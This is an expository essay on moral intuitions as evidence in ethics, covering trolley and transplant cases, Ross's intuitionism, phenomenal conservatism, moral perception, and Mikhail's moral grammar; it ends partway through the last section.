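# Moral intuitions as compressed reasoning: how judgments about cases serve as evidence in ethics

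## What a moral intuition is and how it is used to test a principle

A moral intuition is a moral assessment of a case or a claim that comes to mind without conscious steps of reasoning. Someone who hears of a surgeon killing a healthy patient for his organs will usually find the act wrong at once, before working out why. Moral philosophers rely heavily on such assessments to test general principles. They describe a real or invented situation to which a principle applies, then compare what the principle implies with what people intuitively judge. This procedure is called the method of cases, and an intuition about a particular act or situation is called a case intuition. Philosophers disagree about why a case intuition should count for or against a principle. One answer is that the intuition holds the result of earlier learning or thinking in compressed form.

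Here is a case argument against a principle that many people find attractive when they first hear it:

1. Suppose that one ought always to do whatever saves the most lives.
2. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs, and the only way to save them is to kill one healthy visitor and use his.
3. If the principle is true, the surgeon ought to kill the visitor.
4. But killing the visitor would be wrong.
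5. So the principle is false.

Getting as far as step 3 takes only the facts of the case and a little logic. Step 4 does the damage, and the evidence for it, at least to begin with, is just that it seems so to nearly everyone who considers the case. A defender of the principle can respond in three ways. She can give the principle up. She can amend it, say to "save the most lives unless that requires killing someone", and try the new version on further cases. Or she can keep it and reject the judgment in step 4, which commits her to holding that the surgeon ought to operate and that nearly everyone is mistaken about this. (She might also quibble with step 3: a surgeon who did such things would frighten patients away from hospitals and cost more lives than he saved. The usual answer is to stipulate that nobody will ever find out.)

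### Four cases

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, set a pattern that others have followed. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one. She compared him with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most of us say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, but we are appalled at the idea of the judge framing the innocent man, even though both would sacrifice one person to save five. Foot asked why we judge the two cases differently. She also briefly mentioned killing people for "spare parts".

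Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, turned that last remark into a case called Transplant. You are a surgeon whose transplants always succeed. Five of your patients will die unless they get transplants today. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A young man in excellent health, with the right blood type, has come in for his yearly check-up. You ask him for his organs, and he sympathises but refuses. Everyone Thomson asked said that you may not operate without his consent.

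In Switch, which Thomson calls Bystander at the Switch, you are standing beside a trolley track. A trolley is heading for five workmen, its brakes have failed, and the driver has fainted. You can throw a switch that will turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. Thomson reports that everyone agrees about the version in which the driver makes the choice, as they do about Transplant. For the bystander, she offers only her own feeling that you may throw the switch but are not morally required to, and she notes that some people are uncomfortable with the idea.

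In Footbridge, which she calls Fat Man, you are on a bridge over a trolley track. An out-of-control trolley is heading toward five workmen on the track beyond the bridge, and only a very heavy weight in its path will stop it. The only one available is a fat man leaning over the railing. A small shove would topple him into the trolley's path, killing him and saving the five. Everyone she asked said that you may not push him.

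In the drowning child case, from Singer (1972), *Famine, Affluence and Morality*, you are walking past a shallow pond and see a child drowning in it. You can wade in and pull the child out, but your clothes will get muddy. Singer says you ought to do it. Singer (1997) recounts in *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* that his students agreed unanimously when he later gave them a version in which the rescue also made them miss their first class. Retellings tend to change the details. For example, a summary by the charity Giving What We Can adds a pair of expensive shoes.

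### How a case argument proceeds

Foot's explanation was that we have a stricter duty to avoid injuring people than to aid them. The tram driver must choose between injuring five and injuring one, so he should injure one, whereas the judge would be injuring one man in order to aid others. Thomson took from this the thesis that killing one is worse than letting five die. The thesis fits Transplant, and she tested it on Switch. A bystander who throws the switch kills one person, while a bystander who leaves it alone only lets five die. The thesis therefore forbids him to throw it, but Thomson judged that he may, so she rejected the thesis.

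She then considered the idea, which she traced to Kant, that the surgeon uses the young man merely as a means. One test of this is whether the five could still survive if the one vanished just beforehand. They could in Switch but not in Transplant, so the idea fits both verdicts. But suppose that the side track loops back towards the five, so that only the body of the one man on it keeps the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the man in order to save the five. Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference, so she concluded that the idea of using people merely as a means does not explain the verdicts either.

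Thomson eventually proposed an exemption. If something already threatens several people, you may make it threaten fewer people instead, as long as the means you use do not themselves infringe the rights of those fewer people. Turning a trolley infringes nobody's rights, while toppling a man off a bridge does, even if he lands unhurt. Thomson admitted that it was not clear to her why there should be such an exemption. She defended it on the grounds that it was plausible and fit the clear cases, which makes it a very pure example of testing a principle against intuitions.

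When a principle seems to give the wrong answer about a case, it can be hard to decide whether to give the principle up. Take the claim that killing five is worse than killing one, and change Transplant so that the surgeon himself poisoned the five patients last autumn, hoping to inherit from them. If he now lets them die, he will have killed five people, but if he operates, he will have killed only one. The claim therefore seems to imply that he should operate, which is plainly wrong. Thomson could have called the claim false, but she preferred to deny that it has this implication, because which of two acts is worse does not by itself settle what a person may do. She was also willing to replace the claim with a narrower one about choosing between killing five and killing one here and now.

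Thomson later rejected one of her own judgments too, because of a judgment about a further case. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, the bystander in this case has a third option, which is to turn the trolley onto himself. He need not sacrifice his life, admirable as that would be, but then he may not do the good deed by making the workman die in his place. And if he may not do so when he has three options, it seems that he may not do so when he has two. On this view, the judgment about Switch that had seemed to refute Foot's thesis was wrong.

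Singer also ends up rejecting a common judgment. He starts from the principle that we ought to prevent something bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. The principle applies equally to the child in the pond and to famine victims ten thousand miles away, which makes giving to famine relief a duty. Most people judge that such giving is charity, good to do but not wrong to omit. Singer replied that how people judge has nothing to do with the validity of his conclusion. But he also introduced his principle as one that seems almost uncontroversial, which is itself an intuition about a general claim. He was still relying on intuitions, as people who reject an intuition about a case usually are.

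### Intuitions and their neighbours

Like an intuition, a guess comes without reasoning, but the person guessing does not find it convincing. Cecchini (2022), in *Are moral intuitions intellectual perceptions?*, describes the difference as one of strength. An intuition holds a person's attention, inclines them to assent and resists counterevidence, all to varying degrees. For example, a person may have a very strong intuition that killing babies is wrong and a weaker one that turning the trolley is permissible.

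A gut impulse is an urge to do something or recoil from it, and it need not present anything as right or wrong. People flinch from needles without thinking that injections are immoral. Cecchini gives a harder example, in which Clark grants that there are compelling reasons to think veganism is permissible but is still disposed to call it wrong because he is attached to eating meat. Cecchini does not count this as a moral intuition, because the feeling behind it is Clark's resentment at having his food habits questioned.

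A settled opinion is a belief that a person holds even when she isn't thinking about it, and she may have got it from an argument, a parent or the law. Such opinions are easy to mistake for intuitions. Bedke reports in *Intuitionism in Ethics* that the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick warned that familiarity can make current opinions seem self-evident when they are not. A considered judgment, in John Rawls's sense, is a moral judgment made in conditions that favour accuracy, when the person is informed, calm, confident and has no personal stake. Rawls's term concerns these conditions, while "intuition" concerns the lack of conscious steps, so a judgment may be both or only one of them. For example, a judge's ruling after a week of careful deliberation can be a considered judgment, but it is not an intuition because she reached it through conscious reasoning.

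There are four main accounts of what kind of mental state an intuition is. The simplest is that it is a moral belief that the person has not inferred from other beliefs. Another is that it is an inclination to believe, which one may resist. Many philosophers prefer to call it a seeming, a state in which something appears true to a person whether or not she believes it, as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight. Most of them think this state is intellectual, though some think it is emotional. Psychologists more often identify intuitions with the output of fast, automatic processing, which they call System 1 and contrast with slow, effortful deliberation.

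The belief account has difficulty with someone who is convinced by Thomson's later argument. She believes that throwing the switch is wrong, but it may still seem fine to her. The inclination account can accommodate this, but Bedke points out that one can be inclined to believe something without its seeming true in any intuitive way, perhaps through wishful thinking. He also objects that the fast-processing account lumps intuitions together with hunches and impulses. That account conflicts with the others less than it appears to, because it concerns how the state comes about. Cecchini suggests that moral intuitions might simply be beliefs that fast processing produces.

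### From immediate apprehension to data

The philosophers who first emphasized moral intuition meant more by it than a quick verdict. Francis Hutcheson and David Hume had traced moral judgment to feeling. Richard Price argued against them in 1758 that the understanding perceives rightness directly. On his view, we approve of gratitude because we see that it is right, and any warm feeling comes afterwards. Prichard (1912), in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?*, called the sense of obligation "absolutely underivative or immediate", and compared it with seeing that a three-sided figure must have three angles. He allowed that we may have to think first. I may not appreciate that I should give someone a present until I remember that he once did me a kindness, or that a story is wrong to tell until I realise that it will hurt a listener. But once I know the facts, I recognise the obligation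 without further argument.

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) gave the method of cases its best-known defence. He called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics" and compared them with sense-perceptions in natural science. Scientists can check what people think about nature against sense-experience, but Ross thought we have no more direct access to moral facts than thinking about them, so we have to test ethical theories against the convictions themselves. Convictions can still be mistaken, and Ross held that we should reject one when it conflicts with others that better stand the test of reflection, just as we reject a perception as illusory when it conflicts with more accurate ones.

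Ross applied this to a case about a promise. Keeping it would produce 1,000 units of good for A, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom you have promised nothing. If the right act is always the one with the best consequences, you should break your promise. Ross expected that hardly anyone would agree on reflection. The utilitarian's answer disputes the equivalent of step 3: keeping a promise also adds some amount *x* to general trust and breaking one subtracts some amount *y*, so the true totals are 1,000 + *x* and 1,001 − *y*, and the theory implies that you should keep the promise after all. Ross then raised the immediate good of breaking it to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, with *z* as small as you like. Even after subtracting *y* for the damage to trust, breaking the promise produces *z* more good than keeping it, so the theory again implies that you should break it, and the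 judgment that you shouldn't again counts against the theory. Ross also gave the case of two men dying alone together, where breaking a promise could not damage anybody else's trust.

Ross thought it self-evident that keeping a promise is prima facie right, meaning that it counts in an act's favour. But he thought it only a matter of "probable opinion" that a particular act is right all things considered. Later uses of his view tend to omit this distinction. The verdicts on Transplant and Footbridge are all-things-considered judgments.

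Chappell, in *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness*, objects to the comparison with data, which treats a moral theorist as someone fitting laws to data points. She says that much of science doesn't work this way, and that the comparison leaves out evidence such as first-person testimony. On what slavery did to people, for example, she gives priority to the slaves' own word. Her point about testimony seems a fair criticism of many modern uses of invented cases, but it applies less to Ross. He doubted that any general rules could rank our duties by stringency, so he was hardly trying to fit a simple law to our judgments.

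Intuitionism of Price's and Prichard's kind fell out of favour in the mid-twentieth century, when many philosophers doubted that there were moral facts to apprehend. Rawls, above all in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), brought intuitions back by treating considered judgments as something that principles must fit and may also correct. This approach does not require belief in a special faculty. Much of the later work on trolley and transplant cases proceeds in the same way, with little or nothing about how we come to know moral truths.

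### Causes, support and compression

Ross said that the convictions of "the best people" are the cumulative product of many generations' moral reflection, that they are the foundation a theorist must build on, and that they can be rejected when they conflict. These claims answer three different questions that people often confuse: what causes an intuition, whether it justifies belief, and whether it is conclusive.

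What causes people to have a moral intuition is largely a question for psychology and history, and answering it does not by itself tell us what to believe. Singer suggests, for example, that people may class famine relief as charity rather than duty because societies need rules against killing and stealing in order to function, but can manage without much help for outsiders. He says this would explain the distinction between duty and charity without justifying it. Presumably it would not refute the distinction either, at least without further argument.

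An intuition justifies belief if having it gives a person some reason to think it true. People who believe intuitions do this nearly always take the support to be defeasible, which means that further evidence can outweigh or cancel it. An intuition can therefore count as evidence without settling the question, which is roughly what happened with Thomson's verdict on Switch.

The idea of compressed reasoning is first of all an explanation of what causes intuitions. An intuition is compressed reasoning if it carries the result of earlier learning or thought without showing the steps. Most adults know in this way that seven eights are fifty-six. They don't add anything up, though somebody once did. Foot remarked that we have strong intuitions about certain cases even though the principles involved are hard to see, and Thomson devoted some twenty pages to looking for a principle that matches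 verdicts people reach in seconds. We would expect this difficulty if the verdicts drew on more considerations than anyone can list, but we would also expect it if no principle lay behind them.

Sidgwick listed the conclusions of rapid, half-conscious thinking among the things people mistake for intuitions. The broader definition used here counts them as intuitions, because the person isn't aware of any steps, but calling them intuitions doesn't give them more authority. How far we should trust such a conclusion depends on what produced it. A prejudice picked up in childhood would come to mind just as quickly, and the person would be just as unaware of where it came from.

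## Whether moral intuitions are like perceptions

Many philosophers think that moral intuitions resemble perceptions and deserve similar treatment. People were entitled to believe that there was a cat on the mat because they could see it, long before anyone knew how vision worked. If intuitions are similar, they can count as evidence before we have traced their source, even though a prejudice can come to mind in the same way as a well-founded intuition.

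Philosophers who compare moral intuitions to perceptions mean different things by the comparison. Robert Audi, Robert Cowan and Sarah McGrath mean it more or less literally. They think a person can see with her eyes that an act is cruel. Michael Huemer, George Bealer and Elijah Chudnoff think an intuition is an intellectual seeming, which plays the role in thought that appearances play in vision. Antti Kauppinen, James Hutton and Sabine Roeser think emotions play this role. On their view, indignation presents an act as wrong in the way that fear presents a bear as dangerous.

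### Self-evidence

Ross and other early intuitionists relied on a different idea, self-evidence. Bedke quotes Audi's definition, now the standard one. A self-evident proposition is a truth that you have justification for believing just by adequately understanding it, and that you know if you believe it on that basis. It need not be obvious. One of Audi's examples is that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild, which sounds absurd until you think of a woman carrying her daughter's embryo. Väyrynen (2008) points out in *Some Good and Bad News for Ethical Intuitionism* that someone can understand a self-evident proposition without believing it. So disagreement about a moral principle does not prove that the principle isn't self-evident.

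Most recent intuitionists nevertheless avoid relying on self-evidence. One difficulty is explaining how understanding a moral claim could be enough to justify believing it. In the grandmother case, the meanings of the words plausibly justify the belief. But someone who says that a promise gives us no reason to keep it doesn't seem to have misunderstood any words, as he would have if he denied that a vixen is female. McGrath's example is the claim that it is wrong to encourage children to smoke. This is obvious to most of us, but a person could understand it and have no justification for believing it, presumably because he had never heard what smoking does. Bedke adds that moral philosophers have long thought about the proposed principles and still disagree about them, which is at least surprising if understanding the principles is enough to justify believing them.

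Self-evidence also fits the method of cases badly. Ross did not count all-things-considered verdicts, such as the one on Transplant, as self-evident. Prichard was more willing to count particular verdicts. But a self-evident proposition is by definition true. A person who changes her mind about Switch, as Thomson did, therefore has to say that one of her two verdicts was never self-evident, even if it seemed so. It is simpler to say that throwing the switch seemed permissible to her and that she later decided it wasn't.

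### From seemings to evidence

Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism connects seemings with justification. In Bedke's formulation, if it seems to you that something is so, and you believe it because it seems so, your belief has some defeasible justification. This justification is non-inferential, meaning that the belief has it without resting on other justified beliefs. Wishing or imagining that something is so does not count. Applied to Transplant, the principle gives the following argument:

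1. If it seems to you that something is so, and you have no good reason to doubt it, you have some justification for believing it.
2. When you consider Transplant, it seems to you that the surgeon may not operate.
3. You have no good reason to doubt this.
4. So you have some justification for believing that the surgeon may not operate.
5. If the surgeon may not operate, it is false that one ought always to do whatever saves the most lives.
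6. So you have some justification for believing that this principle is false.

Step 1 is phenomenal conservatism with its exception spelled out. The usual case for it is that the alternative looks unreasonable. Kauppinen, in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, imagines that you are walking in the woods and vividly seem to see a bear in front of you. If you have no reason to distrust your senses, nobody could fault you for having some confidence that the bear is there. Huemer also argues that critics of the principle undermine themselves. Wodak (2019), in *Moral perception, inference, and intuition*, sets out a general form of the argument. If you believe something because it seems true, and its seeming true is no reason to believe it, then your belief is unjustified, even if there are good arguments for it that played no part in your thinking. This threatens a great many beliefs, perhaps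 including the critic's belief that phenomenal conservatism is false. But the argument shows at most that many of our beliefs are unjustified if seemings do not justify beliefs, and many of our beliefs might in fact be unjustified.

One objection to step 1 is that it implies we would still be justified in believing that things were as they seemed even if an evil demon gave us nothing but false experiences. Some philosophers accept this because the demon's victims are doing their best. Others think that a justified belief needs a better connection with the facts, such as coming from a process that usually produces true beliefs.

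Step 2 is about how things seem, so even a utilitarian who believes that the surgeon ought to operate can accept it. Similarly, most of us find it intuitive that for any condition, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it, and many logicians still do even though they know it is false (consider the set of all sets that are not members of themselves). Kauppinen adds a point from the philosopher Ole Koksvik, that believing both a claim and its denial is irrational, but disbelieving what seems true is not irrational in that way.

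Arguments about particular intuitions mostly concern step 3. You might have evidence that the surgeon may operate after all, which would be a rebutting defeater, or evidence that people judge such cases badly, which would be an undercutting one. Step 5 is just logic, but the conclusion is weaker than it may look. Many people also find the principle of saving the most lives intuitive, so by step 1 they have some justification for believing it. Phenomenal conservatism gives some support to both intuitions and doesn't settle which one we should accept.

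### Thinking and feeling

Huemer defines an intuition as a seeming that doesn't depend on inference from other beliefs and that results from thinking about something rather than perceiving, remembering or introspecting it. Bealer takes such seemings to be a basic kind of mental state. Chudnoff thinks they consist of simpler thoughts, as a melody consists of notes. This would explain why some people who look inside themselves for a special intuitive feeling report that there isn't one.

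Kauppinen accepts Huemer's definition but denies that moral intuitions are purely intellectual. It seems true to most of us that nothing can be both blue and yellow all over, but this stirs no feeling in us and doesn't make us want to do anything. Moral intuitions often make us want to act. Kauppinen is fairly convinced that giving money to street beggars does more harm than good. Yet when a weather-worn man in the rain asks him politely, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give, and he feels a pull to do it. He thinks that an emotion explains both the feel of the intuition and the pull, but he doesn't think every emotion can do this. He resents people who drive slowly in good weather, but he doesn't expect everyone else to resent them. When someone cuts in front of him, he does expect others to share his anger, and he thinks that the anger and this expectation together present the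 driver's act as wrong. Roeser's view is slightly different. She holds that moral emotions partly consist of judgments, so she is not strictly talking about seemings.

An obvious objection is that people can judge cases without feeling anything. Kauppinen allows that some emotions are too calm to notice. He also says that after reading about Footbridge 468 times, he may no longer feel anything, in which case he no longer has the intuition, only an attraction to believe what he once intuited. He thinks such attractions give weaker support. This is awkward because it suggests that the people who have thought longest about Footbridge have the weakest intuitive evidence about it, unless they can still draw on their memory of how it first struck them. Kauppinen can fall back on the more modest position that emotions make up only some moral intuitions. He suspects that intuitions about particular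 cases are more often emotional, and intuitions about general principles more often intellectual.

In *Moral Experience*, Hutton argues for the emotional view by varying an example. His topic is how experience can change a person's moral outlook, which is narrower than moral intuition in general. Fred is a utilitarian who has thought carefully about slavery and accepts that it could be justified if it did enough good. Then he watches *Roots*, a television series about American slavery, and decides that slavery is simply wrong and his theory must be false. Barney starts with the same beliefs and watches the same series. He understands what the characters are going through but lacks emotional empathy and feels nothing, and Hutton expects that he would not change his mind. Wilma reads the novel instead. She sees only words on a page, but she is as horrified as Fred and changes her mind as he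 did. The change of mind occurs with the emotion, whether or not the person sees the events depicted, so Hutton thinks the simplest explanation is that the moral experience is the emotion.

Wilma's case is a problem for anyone who thinks that Fred literally saw the wrongness of slavery. Barney's is less convincing. Hutton cites evidence that people who lack emotional empathy tend to judge by applying rules they have learned, but Barney is imaginary, and he differs from Fred in more than what he feels that evening. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* raises the worry, about a similar argument, that someone like Barney may lack the moral concepts that other people have. In that case, people might need emotion to learn to recognise wrongs, even if emotion is not how they recognise them.

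### The burning cat

The best-known example of apparent moral perception comes from Gilbert Harman's *The Nature of Morality* (1977). You round a corner and see young hoodlums pour gasoline on a cat and set fire to it. Harman wrote that you do not have to work anything out, and that "you can see that it is wrong."

*Moral Perception Defended* (Audi 2015) defends the disputed claim that we can see an act's wrongness, and not only the act itself, which a dog could see too. Audi thinks we see wrongness by seeing other things, much as we greet people by raising a hand, and not in the way we see colour. Suppose aid workers are giving one box of food to each of several equally needy families, and you see them give a bigger box to a family smaller than the rest. You have a felt sense of injustice that responds directly to the sizes of the boxes. On Audi's view, this sense and the ordinary seeing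 together make up a perception of injustice. He admits that injustice doesn't look like anything in the way a tree does, but he thinks it is a mistake to expect a picture of it, since nobody expects one when we hear a lie.

Huemer and others object that we can't see wrongness if it has no look. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin McBrayer answers that danger has no single look either. A rattlesnake and a loaded gun look different, but we can see that both are dangerous. This helps the perceptual view, though one could reply that we see the snake and the gun but know, rather than see, that they are dangerous.

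As Wodak explains McGrath's view, you can know by perception that an act is wrong even if wrongness does not appear in your visual experience. In McGrath's example, you see a frustrated adult hit a child across the face in a supermarket car park. Some philosophers think that visual experience contains little more than colours and shapes. Even they should agree that you know by perception that the adult hit the child and hurt her, although hitting and pain are not colours or shapes. You can know that the act was wrong in the same way, since what you see prompts you to believe it immediately, without inference. This version of moral perception is much easier to accept, but it is also a weaker claim. Someone who thinks that we see only a burning cat and then instantly judge the act to be wrong could agree with most of it.

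Väyrynen points out that Harman's example of the burning cat cannot settle whether we perceive wrongness. You might see the cat burning and immediately infer, without noticing, that the act is wrong because you already believe that causing such suffering is wrong. That experience would be much the same as perceiving the wrongness. The act also seems wrong to people who only read about it in Harman's book, so seeing it makes little difference.

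Nearly all the cases that philosophers use to test principles are imagined. Wodak asks us to imagine an adult hitting a child, and says we know right now that what the imagined adult did was wrong. But no child has been hurt, so there is no wrongness to perceive. A defender of moral perception can say that perception was only meant to explain some moral knowledge, and that we know about imagined cases in another way. She then needs two explanations for two kinds of judgment that seem very alike, while a believer in intellectual seemings needs only one. McGrath might reply that we judge imagined cases by drawing on real ones we have seen. That may be true of hitting children, but few of us have watched a surgeon take someone's organs without his consent. So even if people literally see that some acts are wrong, this gives the verdict on Transplant indirect support at best.

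### Whether wrongness explains anything

Harman used the cat example to argue that observations do not support moral claims in the way they support scientific ones. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." To explain why she thought this, we would naturally mention the proton, which made the trail. To explain why you thought the hoodlums' act was wrong, we have to mention what they did to the cat and the moral outlook you brought with you, but we do not seem to need also to assume that the act really was wrong.

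Nicholas Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that we should ask what you would have thought if the act had not been wrong. The hoodlums could not have done exactly the same thing for the same reasons and not been wrong, so something else would have had to be different. Perhaps they would have been burning leaves, and then you would not have thought they were doing wrong. Your reaction therefore did depend on whether the act was wrong. Sturgeon also noted that we give moral explanations all the time, as when we say Hitler did what he did because he was depraved. The physicist relies on background theory too, since someone who had never heard of protons would see only a trail. If we may assume that her theory is roughly true when we explain what she saw, it seems unfair to forbid the same assumption about your moral views.

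The point about background theory is good, but Sturgeon's test is rather easy to pass. If the fuel gauge had read empty, the car would have stopped, but the gauge's reading would not have caused it to stop. Wrongness might likewise accompany cruelty without having any effect. Sturgeon's reply should reassure people who already believe that burning cats for fun is wrong and wonder whether Harman has given them a reason to stop believing it, but it offers little to someone who wants to be shown that there are moral facts.

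A related objection is that we can perceive only what we are in causal contact with, and that moral properties cause nothing. McBrayer answers that this depends on what moral properties are. If wrongness is a natural property, such as causing needless suffering, we are in contact with it whenever we see the suffering. If it is something over and above the natural facts, it still cannot vary unless they do, so whoever responds correctly to those facts will also respond correctly to the wrongness, and our beliefs about it need not be right only by accident. But this assumes that we respond correctly to the natural facts, and responding consistently is not enough to show that, since a person with terrible moral views also responds to them quite consistently.

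The causal objection is less worrying for intellectual seemings. People know a good deal of arithmetic, even though numbers presumably do not cause anything. Bedke notes that most philosophers have given up the idea that we can know only about things that affect us causally. However, we can prove most of our beliefs about arithmetic from a few axioms that hardly anyone disputes, and ethics has nothing comparable.

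### Attention, training and background beliefs

What people learn affects what they notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a new worker at a conservation centre whose supervisor keeps pointing out a plant called Queen Anne's lace. After a while it stands out to her from the other plants. Some philosophers think that her visual experience has changed, and others think that she sees the same thing but thinks something new about it. Moral training might work either way. A child whose parents teach her to recognise bullying may come to see certain kinds of teasing differently, or she may just be quicker to judge them.

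Väyrynen, following the philosopher James Pryor, argues that an intuition can be independent evidence even if it depends on moral beliefs we already hold. Background beliefs can cause you to have an experience, be necessary for you to have the relevant thought at all, or give you reason to doubt what you experience. None of this makes your justification inferential, because that would require it to rest partly on the background beliefs themselves. Pryor gives the example of sunglasses, which affect your experiences but do not justify any of your beliefs. Väyrynen's own example is a loud rock concert at which a friend turns to you and you hear her say "Awesome solo!" Your brain has used the movements of her face and your knowledge of the context to repair a garbled sound, but you still know what she said because you heard her say it.

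David Faraci raises the worry in another form. Norm can see that Vera is angry because he sees her scowl and knows that angry people scowl. Faraci argues that, in the same way, we can see that a father's hug is good only if we already know how such hugs relate to goodness, and that knowledge must have come from somewhere else. As a possible answer, Väyrynen suggests that training may give us a disposition to perceive moral qualities rather than premises to reason from, just as someone who can read English simply sees what a sign means. Väyrynen calls this speculative, and it concerns how we get our justification more than whether our training was good, since bad training would also produce dispositions.

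Wu has recently made the attractive proposal that many claims about moral perception are really about attention. A host might notice that nobody has spoken to one of her guests for an hour. To notice this, she only has to look in the right place, which she may do because she is kind. She does not need to perceive a special moral quality that the others miss. The experimental evidence does not count against Wu's proposal. Hutton cites a critical review by the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, who found that experiments on "moral perception" had not separated effects on attention from changes in what people perceive.

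Hutton would say that attention cannot explain why Fred changed his mind. Fred had already considered the suffering that slavery causes, and he held principles on which enough good could outweigh it, so on Hutton's view, looking harder at the same facts should not have changed his verdict. But a person can know that something causes terrible suffering and still badly underestimate how terrible it is. *Roots* might have changed Fred's mind by making him attend to the suffering properly for the first time. If so, he came to grasp the ordinary facts better, and his new verdict was perhaps better informed for that reason.

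### When a prejudice seems true

Imagine a man who grew up among people who abhorred interracial marriage. When he meets an interracial couple, their marriage seems wrong to him immediately and without inference, and he assumes that any decent person would agree. Phenomenal conservatism implies that unless he has good reason to doubt this seeming, he has some justification for believing that the marriage is wrong.

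A defender of the principle can say that the man does have good reason to doubt his reaction. He has probably heard that other people disagree, and he may know quite well where the reaction comes from. Kauppinen accepts the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's list of warning signs, which includes partiality, disagreement, emotions that cloud judgment and disreputable sources. He thinks we should trust our moral emotions only after getting our facts straight, setting our interests aside and trying to take up a point of view that anyone could share. This would rule out many prejudices. But a man in an isolated village where everyone felt the same way might have none of these reasons to doubt himself, and he might sincerely believe that he had taken up the shared point of view. The defender then has to say that this villager, much like the demon's victims, has a little justification for his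 vile belief. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can require intuitions to come from a reliable source. But then our own verdict on Transplant would count only if its source is reliable, and we can't show that by pointing out that the verdict seems true.

Disagreement adds to the difficulty. Kieran Setiya, whose argument Wodak discusses, starts with two friends who are equally good at judging close finishes in horse races. If you think horse A won and your friend thinks horse B did, you should both become unsure. Now suppose you meet a stranger from a community as large as your own. His moral beliefs fit his intuitions as well as yours fit yours, but his intuitions are shocking. For example, it seems to him that everyone should be utterly selfish. If intuitions are like perceptions, it seems you should become unsure here too, but Setiya thinks that would be the wrong response to a moral monster.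 Wodak replies that you had positive reason to think your friend was as good a judge as you, and you have no such reason in the stranger's case. That seems right, and it may be enough to let you keep your belief, although the stranger can equally say that he has no reason to think you are as good a judge as he is.

We have more ways to check eyesight than moral intuition. When a stick in water looks bent, we can feel that it is straight, and if our eyes were usually wrong we would soon be walking into things. A community whose moral intuitions were usually wrong might never meet such clear evidence of its error. The comparison with perception helps explain how a verdict on Transplant can come at once, deserve some initial credence and still be mistaken. But the same could be true of the villager's verdict on the marriage, so to find out whether our own intuitions are reliable we would need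 to know something about how we came to have them.

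## Whether moral intuitions are inferences we do not notice

A person might reach a moral intuition by reasoning she does not notice. Someone who hears about Transplant has to grasp that the young man has refused, that the operation will kill him and that his organs will save the five. Her mind may get from these facts to a verdict by steps she is unaware of. If so, we could still ask whether those steps were good ones.

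In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick wrote that people can mistake "conclusions from rapid and half-unconscious processes of reasoning" for intuitions. He thought that only more careful reflection could prevent this, and that it helps to talk to other people and to look into where a judgment came from.

Careful reflection may well expose half-unconscious reasoning, but it is unlikely to expose wholly unconscious reasoning. A person could reflect as hard as she liked, find no steps and conclude that she had a genuine intuition, even though a psychologist had good evidence that there were steps. Sidgwick would still have let her call it an intuition, because he held that no inquiry into a judgment's causes can settle whether it seems, on reflection, to be known intuitively. He also denied that having causes makes a judgment suspect, since all our beliefs have them. So we can agree with Sidgwick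 about what it is like to have an intuition and still think that inference produces it.

### Inference as a process and as support

"Inference" can mean a mental process or a way one belief supports another. A judgment is psychologically inferential if it comes from a process that moves from information to a conclusion, whether or not the person notices it. It is inferentially justified if its justification depends on the justification of other beliefs.

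Suppose a friend calls to say she is fine, and you can tell at once that she has been crying. Your brain has presumably compared her pitch, pace and breathing with how she usually sounds, so your judgment is psychologically inferential. But you have no beliefs about the pitch of her voice and couldn't say what was different about it, so your judgment can hardly rest on such beliefs. If it is justified, that is because of how she sounds to you, or because you are good at recognising when she is upset.

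A moral judgment can draw on several facts without resting on a belief that connects them. Suppose a manager publicly congratulates a junior colleague on "finally" finishing a report, and you immediately find this cruel. You must have taken into account the word "finally", the audience and the difference in rank. But you may never have formed the belief that public praise can humiliate someone, in which case that belief does not justify your judgment.

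Evidence of unconscious inference therefore does not refute the view that intuitions have non-inferential justification, but it may still give us reason to doubt a particular intuition. Suppose your brain treated your friend's blocked nose as a sign of crying, when your friend only has a cold. Your judgment is then mistaken because of an assumption you never consciously made, and learning about the cold would give you an undercutting defeater. Someone would be in the same position if she learned that her moral verdicts depended on a false assumption about, say, what women are capable of.

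### A grammar of actions

English speakers can hear that "the dog big barked" is wrong, though many of them would struggle to state the rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky explained abilities of this kind by supposing that speakers unconsciously know a grammar. John Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) applies similar concepts and models to moral knowledge. On this account, a person who hears about a case first analyses the act and then applies rules to the result. In Footbridge, the steps go roughly as follows:

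1. She puts the events in order: the shove, the fall, the collision, the trolley stopping, the five surviving.
2. She works out what causes what. The collision kills the man and also stops the trolley.
3. She picks out the good and bad effects. The five survive and the man dies. The shove also leads to harmful contact to which he has not consented, which lawyers call battery.
4. She works out what the person pushing intends. Without evidence to the contrary, she assumes that he is aiming at the good effect. Whatever brings that effect about is his means, and anything else he causes is a side effect. The man's body has to hit the trolley for the plan to work, so the battery is a means.
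5. She applies the rules. One forbids intentional battery and intentional killing. Another, the principle of double effect, permits an otherwise acceptable act with a bad side effect if the good outweighs the bad and there is no better alternative. The battery was intended, so the act is forbidden.

In Switch, turning the trolley is enough to save the five. Hitting the workman does nothing to help save them, so it is a side effect and the act is permissible. The rules forbid the surgeon to operate in Transplant. But they also appear to forbid the bystander to turn the trolley when the side track loops back towards the five, because he then needs the workman's body to stop it. Thomson judged that he may turn it, so these rules do not fit everyone's considered judgments.

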